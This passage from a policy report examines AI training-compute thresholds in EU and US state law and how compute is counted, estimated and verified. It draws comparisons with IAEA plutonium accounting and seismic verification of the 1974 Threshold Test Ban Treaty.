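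The 10^23 figure also has less legal weight than the 10^25 one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer just above 10^23 would need a good argument for ignoring the number.

### The rules in late 2026

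| Rule | Training compute above | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | None | Keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
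| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | More than $500 million a year, for the fuller duties | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents; larger developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | More than $500 million a year | From January 2027, publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state |

The two state rows are provisional. They give the commonly reported terms, so anyone relying on them should first check the enacted statutes. The table omits Illinois's SB 315, a statute that developers with business there also need to consult.

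The states took the number from the revoked federal order, or at least settled on the same one, and added a test of the developer's size. This second test developed in Wiener's earlier California bill, SB 1047, which began in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 operations alone. The version the legislature passed covered models only if their training compute also cost more than $100 million, though it included some modified versions of such models at lower thresholds, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. The governor vetoed it that September.

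At 2024 prices, the bill's two tests were nearly equivalent, since Clark put the cost of 10^26 operations at $104 million. Once the price of computation had halved, 10^26 operations would have cost about $52 million, and a model would have needed nearly twice as many to reach $100 million. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective threshold every year without the legislature acting. That is an advantage if the threshold is meant to keep cheaper models out of the rules, but not if it is meant to track risk, because cheaper chips don't make a model safer.

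A revenue test has a different weakness because it measures the company instead of the model. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars but sold very little could train one of the world's largest models and still fall below $500 million in revenue. California's basic duties would still apply to it because they depend on compute alone, which is a good reason to keep a few duties of that kind.

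All these thresholds apply to training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory code, and found that none bases a duty on the compute a company uses to run a finished model.

### Training compute as a first filter

A number copied from past models is a weak basis for regulation if the regulator treats it as a measurement of danger. Heim and Koessler make a narrower case for it. In their account, a regulator first decides which risk to reduce and which models could pose it, then picks a metric and a threshold, and finally chooses the duties. If the metric is crude but convenient, it should trigger only duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse.

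The case for compute begins with scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data, such as the next word in a text. More compute reliably lowers loss, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because people rely on it more widely.

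Each of these links is imperfect, and the errors compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk are each 0.8, and that each step depends only on the one before. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A strong scaling law therefore doesn't guarantee a strong link to harm. In practice, the last link may well be the weakest, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

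Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote in 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, so the two sides disagree less about how strongly compute and risk are related than about how a weak correlation can be used. A correlation of 0.5 would be a poor reason to ban a model, but it could be a good reason to examine one model before another if the examination takes little effort.

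Developers can also estimate compute in advance, so a regulator can require some precautions from the first day of training. Security against theft is the clearest example, because a thief can copy a model before anyone has tested it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that developers may not learn what a system can do until after they have released it.

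Cloud companies can also check the figure to some extent. They know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and multiplying those by the chip's rated speed gives an upper limit on the number of operations performed.

Finally, a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups without anyone having to define a "small developer", because the cost of computing rises in proportion to the number of operations. Falling prices weaken this protection, as the EU's threshold shows, but developers near the threshold are still much better funded than most.

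Regulators in other fields work the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration, and carries out a fuller study only if it has. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services. Regulators can learn little from a user count about what is on a platform, but they can use it to identify where a problem would affect the most people.

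Pistillo and colleagues also conclude that compute should trigger further scrutiny and shouldn't be an end in itself. Heim is a co-author, so the article adds legal detail but little independent support.

The argument fits the US order better than the EU Act. Heim and Koessler hold that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, other things being equal, because errors then burden the developer more. Yet the EU attaches heavier duties to 10^25 than the United States attached to 10^26. Heim and Koessler accept the Act mainly because a developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and because codes of practice can match safety measures to test results. That is a reasonable defence, although a developer may have to do much of the testing before it can prove that its model should have been exempt.

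### From triggers to ceilings

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to 10^26 by asking what would happen if curing cancer required a model that large. The US order would have let a company train the model and report it to the government, so his question is a weak argument against a reporting trigger. It is a much stronger argument against a ceiling, which forbids the training run.

Several people have proposed ceilings on AI training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button", a global system to stop training runs above a critical amount of compute. Regulators would track advanced chips from factory to user and license their use. In some versions, limits built into the hardware would make large runs technically impossible. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on compute to one on capability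 because tests for known dangers can miss failures that nobody has thought of.

The published figures don't follow a simple pattern. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 operations as an "initial ceiling", but crossing it would only bring closer scrutiny, so it is a trigger. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) gives an example of an actual prohibition, set at 10^27, ten times the US trigger and a hundred times the EU one. Belfield cites a forecast that a run of 2 × 10^29 could be possible by 2030, which is 200 times Aguirre's limit.

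People often say that a ceiling should be lower than a trigger and include a safety margin. The second half of this is right. A regulator who expects danger at some amount of compute has to set the ceiling below it, because a developer can stay under the limit in training and still end up with a more capable model than the regulator had in mind. The calculation looks like this:

Ceiling = D ÷ (P × A × M)

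Here D is the training compute at which the regulator expects a model to be dangerous. P is the gain from improvements after the main training run, which Heim and Koessler put at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more compute. A is the gain from better algorithms before the next revision of the limit, and M allows for errors in measuring compute.

Suppose the regulator sets D, the point at which it expects danger, at 10^27. With P at 20, A at 3 and M at 2, the margin is 120 and the ceiling is about 8 × 10^24, slightly below the EU's trigger. With P at 5, A at 1.5 and M at 1.2, the margin is 9 and the ceiling is about 1.1 × 10^26. The ceiling can thus vary more than tenfold even when D stays the same. The values for A and M are only illustrations, and D is itself a guess. A regulator should publish each factor separately, so that critics can see whether the margin reflects one plausible developer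 or several worst cases multiplied together.

Whether the ceiling should also be lower than a trigger is a separate question. Heim and Koessler's rule that stricter duties need higher thresholds suggests it should be higher. The disagreement is mainly about how bad the harm would be. Suppose that scrutinising a model costs $10 million and prevents half of the expected harm, while banning it prevents all of the harm but gives up $1 billion in benefits. Each measure is worth its cost once the probability of harm passes the level shown here.

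| Measure | If the harm would cost $100 billion | If the harm would cost $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| Ban | 1% | 0.01% |

In each column, a ban requires a probability 50 times higher than scrutiny does, which supports Heim and Koessler. But someone who fears the larger harm would ban a model at a probability of 0.01%, while someone who fears the smaller harm would not yet inspect it. Advocates of a pause fear losses up to human extinction and doubt that scrutiny would prevent half of the harm, so they can consistently set a ceiling below other people's triggers. A single regime with one view of the harm, however, should set its trigger below its ceiling.

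In Aguirre's example of this arrangement, companies would register every run above 10^25, a hundredth of the amount at which the ban begins. A developer whose runs grew fourfold a year would take more than three years to go from the registration threshold to the ban, so the regulator would usually know about the company and its data centres long before a violation became likely. Belfield proposes an international scheme that relies on such lower thresholds without a fixed ceiling. States would supervise their largest training runs, an international agency would check that supervision, and countries outside the system couldn't import advanced chips.

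A ceiling also needs inspectors who can notice a violation in time. Aguirre's example limits training to 10^27 operations and caps the speed of running an AI system at 10^20 operations a second. A machine of that speed, switched to training and used at full capacity, would reach the training limit in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. That interval corresponds to the IAEA's conversion time, and inspectors who came only once a year could miss the entire run.

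## Writing counting rules and measuring against the number

Two honest people could apply a ceiling of 10^27 operations to the same model and get different totals. One might count only the main training run, while the other adds the computing used to generate the training data. They might also disagree about how heavily the chips were used. A threshold therefore needs a counting rule, which specifies what to include in the total, and a way to measure that total with a known error.

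The kind of error matters as well as its size. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, so it tends to cancel out over many measurements. Systematic error, or bias, pushes every measurement in the same direction, so taking more measurements doesn't reduce it. Inspectors of plutonium plants and nuclear tests have struggled mostly with bias, and regulators of AI may too.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

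The parameter method starts from the model's design. A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token in training, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

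The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text a model handles at once. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares it with a more detailed calculation for the same model. About 5% of Llama's training used very long texts, and the detailed figure came to 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% higher than the formula's. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the earlier paper with Koessler, so the study isn't an independent check on that paper's case for compute thresholds, but the arithmetic is easy to repeat.

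A larger mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 with all the parameters and 6 × 10^24 with the active ones. The lower figure is correct because inactive parameters need no arithmetic. Anyone who used the advertised size would put the model above the American threshold when it is below the European one.

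The hardware method starts from the chips:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the training time, but not the utilisation, could only place the total between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25 operations.

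That range doesn't matter for Llama, since all of it is above the EU threshold, but it would matter for a model near a threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) used the hardware method on an unnamed image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. Assuming 50% utilisation, the result is 1.08 × 10^23, just above the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. Assuming 45%, it is 9.7 × 10^22, just below.

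Erben and colleagues report that the two methods give similar estimates when developers disclose everything needed, and differ by at most a factor of two when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. They recommend asking developers for both estimates and taking the harmonic mean, a type of average that gives more weight to the lower value. If one method gives 7 × 10^24 and the other 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24 and the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25. The choice of average can therefore determine whether a model crosses 10^25, so a regulator should make that choice before seeing any results.

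### What goes into the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, this includes activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data (training material produced by another AI model) and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). The European Commission decided it couldn't list everything that counts because methods change too fast. It adopted a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gave examples of what they may leave out.

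The table applies this rule and the one Erben and colleagues proposed to a hypothetical model. Their rule counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters or produces training signals specific to the model in its current state.

| Use of compute | Operations | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
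| Fine-tuning | 5 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | 2 × 10^24 | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 5 × 10^23 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Failed experiments | 3 × 10^24 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training a larger model for this one to imitate | 2 × 10^25 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Total | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 |

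The developer used 3.4 × 10^25 operations in all. The guidelines count about a third of them, which puts the smaller model just inside the systemic-risk class, while the proposal would leave it just outside. Most of the operations went into the larger model, and neither rule counts those, although the smaller model may get much of its ability from them. The guidelines also exclude failed experiments, on the grounds that they help only through what the researchers learn from them.

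The guidelines count the work of generating synthetic data, including data the developer discards. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100. It needn't count publicly available synthetic data, because it may not be able to tell that data from anything else on the internet. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, arguing that a counting rule shouldn't treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

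The guidelines are closer to the law here, because the recital expressly names synthetic data, but they are harder to apply. A developer that buys private data from a supplier, or generates data with another company's model over the internet, usually can't see how much computing the other company used, so it will have to estimate the figure.

The two rules also differ on mixture-of-experts models that a developer builds out of existing ones. Suppose a developer combines ten trained models this way, each of which took 2 × 10^24 operations. The guidelines add up the compute behind all the parameters, which gives 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would by default use the largest single figure, 2 × 10^24, because the new model mostly draws on abilities that its parts already have. If the developer instead merged the ten by averaging their parameters, Erben and colleagues would also add up the compute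 spent on each, counting any shared starting model once. They accept that a regulator might have to change their approach if developers began to hide compute by combining models.

Exclusions also make the hardware method less useful. Developers often have chips repeat certain calculations to save memory, and the guidelines let them leave the repeated work out of the total, but a meter on the chips still records it. If evaluations or excluded models ran on the same machines, the developer has to separate their share afterwards. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators to avoid exempting particular techniques. The guidelines contain a fair number of such exemptions, and each one makes the total a little harder to check from outside.

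At the lower threshold of 10^23, the guidelines use a narrower count, covering only the compute that directly updates the parameters. That seems sensible, because smaller developers get a simpler calculation and an error there matters less when the duties are lighter.

### The error allowed

A developer may use any estimation method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. It must record its assumptions and report the figure to two significant digits. Every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision.

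A reported 8 × 10^24 could therefore mean a true value anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. Any reported value between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 is consistent with a true value on either side of the threshold. Within that range, the developer's central estimate determines whether it must notify. A developer that estimates 9.5 × 10^24 doesn't have to, although the true figure could easily be above the threshold.

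I would not expect this to matter much at the frontier.

At fourfold growth a year, leading developers increase their training compute by 30% in less than three months, so an honest error of that size shifts the date a company crosses the threshold by two or three months either way. This margin of error matters more for companies whose training compute stays near 10^25.

Outsiders' estimates have far larger errors. In mid-2025 the technology news site The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be. More than a third of the candidates were therefore uncertain, even though the counting rule at that threshold is the simpler of the two.

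### Modified models and the duty to notify

Many companies train existing models further, and giving each of them a developer's full duties would extend the rules to thousands of small adjustments. The European Commission therefore treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is an ordinary general-purpose one.

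The guidelines make the test relative because the same extra data takes more compute to process on a larger model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to training on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A company could use 10^25 operations to modify Llama, enough to train a model at the systemic-risk threshold from scratch, without becoming the provider of the modified model. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the test and describe it as forward-looking.

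One known case suggests that a third is too high. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages of training, which improved the model's reasoning. If another company had done the same work on DeepSeek's earlier model, it would have produced a much better reasoner with 20 ÷ 80, or a quarter, of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold. The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that such a company was a provider, but it couldn't use the threshold to support that argument.

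The original developer gets no such allowance. The guidelines treat everything it does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If it trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10^24, the total crosses the threshold and the developer must notify.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate its total training compute before the main run begins, since it must reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is below 10^25, it must keep tracking the compute it actually uses. A developer that contests the classification remains subject to the duties while the Commission considers its argument.

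Exactly when a developer "knows" is less clear. Erben and colleagues set out what it can tell at each stage:

| Stage | Time before training starts | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months | Maximum compute available, rough size of the model |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months | Architecture, amount of data, a preliminary plan |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks | Estimates based on smaller trial runs |
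| Committing resources | Up to 2 weeks | Final configuration and a reliable total |

They recommend the last of these as the trigger. Developers would then have two more weeks to send the notice, so the Commission might hear about a model only after training has begun, though still early in a run that typically takes two to six months. An earlier trigger would give the Commission more time to prepare but would produce notices about models that developers then redesigned or abandoned.

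### What outsiders can verify

The Commission can now demand evidence from developers, though checking a figure is harder than asking for it. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began.

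The easiest way to check a training run that a developer has declared is to compare the parameter estimate with the hardware estimate. A regulator could add a third estimate based on the electricity the run consumed. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. They are this cautious because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. But tenfold is a very generous tolerance, equal to the difference between the EU and American thresholds, and a threefold or fourfold gap would surely justify some questions.

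The more serious weakness is that the developer supplies all these figures. If it understates its tokens and chip-hours in the same proportion, the two estimates will still agree, so comparing them catches carelessness and clumsy fraud but not careful fraud.

Cloud companies' rental records are more independent, but they give only an upper limit on a run's size. They also show how the chips were connected, and tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for two months are a strong sign of a large training run. However, some AI developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as the cloud company. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation. A customer could also split its work among several cloud companies.

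Undeclared runs are harder to find. Regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must under anti-money-laundering laws. They could also map large computing clusters using public announcements, chip sales, electricity use and, as a last resort, satellite images. Such a search is feasible for now because few companies have enough chips. It would identify the companies able to train a large model, but the regulator would still have to find out which of them had done so.

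Another approach uses test results to check declared compute. Since more compute tends to produce better scores, a model that scores unusually well for its declared compute may have used more. It may also have used better algorithms or data, so a high score is only a reason to question the developer. Erben and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, who can report a hidden run directly. Chips that securely log their computations would give much stronger assurance, but the technology isn't ready and would need cooperation across the world's chip industry.

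A regulator can check a declared total to within roughly a factor of two if the developer is honest, but has no dependable way to rule out an undeclared run. That weakness matters most for a ban, because a violator then has much more to gain from lying.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have much better access than AI regulators. They can enter the plant, take samples and install instruments. Even so, measurement error at a large plant can exceed the amount they are trying to detect.

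The difficulty arises at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, as liquids or powders. Inspectors can count sealed cans, but they can only measure a solution flowing through pipes. The operator draws up a balance for each accounting period, usually a year, and compares the plutonium that should be there with the plutonium it measures. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)

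Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg, or five significant quantities (SQs). Someone may have stolen it, or nothing may be missing. Plutonium sticks to the inside of equipment, collects in scrap and goes out with the waste, and every measurement has an error. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) note in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that some of this residue may be found only when workers dismantle and clean out the equipment.

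To judge whether 40 kg is alarming, inspectors need the standard error of the MUF, which describes how far the MUF typically is from zero when nobody has taken anything. If the individual errors are independent, inspectors square them, add them up and take the square root. At this plant, an error of 0.7% is about 56 kg, and errors of that size on the plutonium entering and the plutonium leaving combine to about 80 kg, or 1% of the yearly flow. The IAEA expected an error of 1% at reprocessing plants in 1990 and still did in 2001.

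If the standard error is 80 kg and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have to set the alarm threshold at 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to understate the loss as to overstate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.65 standard errors larger, for a total of 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities (SQs).

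| Plutonium removed in a year | SQs | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

The most damaging result is in the second row, where taking enough plutonium for a bomb raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. The yearly balance alone is therefore almost useless for detecting the removal. To detect 8 kg with the desired confidence, inspectors would need a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the flow, which is about 33 times smaller than their current 1%.

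Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out this problem in 1990. Kuperman and colleagues give 246 kg for a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, also with a 1% error. Their figure is lower than 264 kg because it corresponds to about 7,500 kg of plutonium in the fuel instead of 8,000 kg.

### What the IAEA does about the error

According to Kuperman and colleagues, the agency acknowledged that it couldn't meet its goal of a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of one SQ at such plants. It adopted an "accountancy verification goal" based on the smallest loss its measurements could be expected to reveal. The critics object that the agency lowered its standard to fit its instruments. They are right that a plant can meet the new goal while 30 bombs' worth of material goes missing. But publishing the detectable loss is more candid than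 keeping an unreachable goal of 8 kg, provided the agency reports it as a shortfall.

The agency can also reply that the original goals were never binding. Cochran (2005), a critic, confirms this in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. But governments that rely on the agency's conclusions still need to know how much plutonium could go missing without triggering an alarm.

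A more substantial answer is to close the balance more often, because less plutonium then passes through the plant between balances and a 1% error is a smaller amount of material.

| Interval | Plutonium processed | Standard error at 1% | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

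On these figures, weekly accounting would detect the sudden loss of one SQ, as Miller also concluded. But 52 tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce two or three false alarms, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many may ignore the system or switch it off. Inspectors could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% a week, or about 5% a year, though the detectable loss would then rise to about 7.3 kg, still just under one SQ.

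A full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week because workers have to clean out the equipment first. "Near-real-time accountancy" therefore relies on instruments that estimate the plutonium inside working tanks and pipes. The instruments' errors come on top of the 1% in the table and can be considerable.

Bias is the other obstacle, and it matters most if a state takes the plutonium slowly. Suppose it removes 1 kg a week, or 52 kg a year. No single week looks unusual, so inspectors have to add the weeks together. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, the standard error for the year is about 11 kg, and inspectors are almost certain to notice. If a badly calibrated instrument causes the same 1% error every week, the errors don't cancel, the standard error is 80 kg again, and the chance of detection is only about 16%. Frequent accounting therefore protects well against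 sudden theft but poorly against slow theft, unless the agency can also remove the bias.

Seals and cameras can cover part of what remains. Operators have fitted seals to tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the pools where spent fuel arrives, so that a diversion would leave a broken seal or a recording even if it was too small to show in the balance. Kuperman and colleagues accept that these measures are useful but point out that much of a reprocessing plant is a maze of pipes, valves and pumps that nobody can film or seal. A camera also can't measure how much plutonium is in a pipe. The combined chance of detection is certainly higher than the 6% in the table but hard to quantify, because nobody knows how likely a well-prepared state is to defeat a particular seal.

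### Tokai and Rokkasho

Japan's plants at Tokai provide the best-known record of these problems under IAEA inspection. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine SQs, had built up in the equipment of a reactor fuel plant there. The operator had an explanation, and inspectors could estimate the residue with instruments but couldn't measure it precisely in place. After a long and expensive clean-up, the amount unaccounted for fell below 10 kg.

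The nearby reprocessing plant had a larger discrepancy. In 2003 Japanese authorities acknowledged that, over some 25 years, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the amount calculated to be in the spent fuel. They later attributed 147 kg to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg, or about seven SQs. The plant had separated nearly seven tonnes in that time, so the remainder was under 1% of the total and in line with ordinary measurement error. There is no evidence that anyone diverted the plutonium. Still, the authorities took decades to explain the discrepancy, which was too long to meet a goal of one month.

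The Tokai figures also show how much the total depends on the counting rule. The first total compared measured plutonium with an estimate of what the reactors had produced. The revision changed what counted as a known loss, although the plutonium itself was the same. An inspectorate should decide in advance how to treat waste, decay and residue, because a correction made after a large discrepancy appears will look like an excuse even when it is sound.

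The critics' arithmetic describes plants like Rokkasho, in northern Japan, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about eight tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA and Japan prepared for inspections there with an on-site laboratory, near-real-time accounting and instruments that monitor the solutions in the tanks. The operator began trials with real spent fuel in 2006 but has repeatedly postponed commercial operation, so the evidence comes mainly from the design and the trials rather than from full production. The design clearly improves on Tokai's but doesn't remove the 1% error, and in 2014 Kuperman and colleagues doubted that instruments had improved enough for frequent accounting to deliver its full benefit.

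### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapons tests with yields above 150 kilotons of TNT. Neither side could enter the other's test site, so each had to estimate yields from distant earthquake detectors.

The governments foresaw that a designer might miscalculate, and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. A later protocol counted explosions within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second as a single test, and their combined yield had to stay within the limit. These counting rules were sensible, but they didn't help with measuring the yield.

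Seismologists estimate yield from an explosion's magnitude, using a formula of this kind:

Magnitude = a + b × log10(yield)

The value of b is roughly 0.8, and a depends on the geology. American scientists knew the value of a best for their own site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that weakens them less. An explosion there produces a larger magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada, so using the Nevada value of a overstates its yield.

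The dispute was over how much to subtract. In the table, b is 0.8, and the Nevada formula gives a yield of 400 kilotons for a hypothetical Soviet test.

| Correction for geology (magnitude units) | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 225 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 169 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 126 kilotons |

A correction that looks tiny on the magnitude scale can determine whether the same recording indicates a gross violation, a marginal one or a lawful test. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists replied that the administration's correction was too small. More recordings couldn't settle the argument, because the same bias affected the magnitude readings for every Soviet test at the site.

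If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will push about half of the estimates over the limit even when the correction is perfect. A few high estimates are therefore weak evidence of a violation, and analysts have to look at the whole series. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, did so in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) and found the pattern consistent with Soviet compliance.

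The seismologists needed an explosion at Semipalatinsk whose yield they knew by other means. In the 1974 treaty, the two governments agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of selected past tests, but only on ratification. The United States held back from ratifying partly because it doubted that it could verify the limit, and so it did not receive the data that might have reduced that doubt. A regime that depends on calibration should begin it before the limit takes full legal effect.

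The two governments broke the deadlock with a joint experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each team placed a cable in a hole close to the device. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and the teams calculated the yield from the wave's speed, without relying on seismic waves that had travelled through thousands of kilometres of rock.

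The Soviet explosion gave seismologists a reference measurement for the site, which supported a substantial correction to their yield estimates. The correction considerably weakened the American accusations, although one explosion couldn't establish the yield of every earlier test. AI regulators could use the same method at much lower cost. They could estimate compute from electricity use or benchmark scores for a few models whose developers had fully documented it, and learn how biased their estimates were before accusing anyone.

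A new protocol, signed in June 1990, allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. It took effect with the treaty that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

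## Checking whether training compute picks out the risky models

A regulator can check a compute threshold for AI models much as a doctor checks a screening test. It chooses a measure of risk that doesn't depend on compute and decides what score counts as risky. Then it takes some models whose compute and score are both known, and counts the risky models below the threshold (false negatives) and the other models above it (false positives). It should decide what score counts as risky before it sees the results, because otherwise it can pick one that makes the threshold look good.

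Choosing a measure to compare with training compute is the hard part. Ideally it would be a test of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, but results that can be compared across models are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually admit outside testers under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. A measure of general capability is easier to find, and it is a fair test of the EU's threshold because the AI Act's own standard is "high impact capabilities". However, it does not show whether the most capable models are also the riskiest.

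One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Another was designed for the AI Act. In *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren ran four benchmarks on 33 models and combined the results like this:

Score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

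The letters stand for a model's results, from 0 to 1, in general knowledge (K, from the benchmark MMLU-Pro), difficult science questions (S, from GPQA-diamond), competition mathematics (M, from MATH-level-5) and programming (P, from HumanEval). The weights come from principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combination of results that best separates the models. The formula doesn't include compute, so the score can serve as an independent check. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues treated OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as the borderline case.

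### Twelve models and three errors

The table covers the twelve models from their list whose developers have published both parameter and training token counts. The compute figures and verdicts were calculated for this report and are not published findings. Compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, and the threshold is the EU's 10^25 floating-point operations. A model counts as a real case if it scores at least as high as GPT-4o.

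| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | False positive |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | False negative |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | −0.02 | Rightly exempt |
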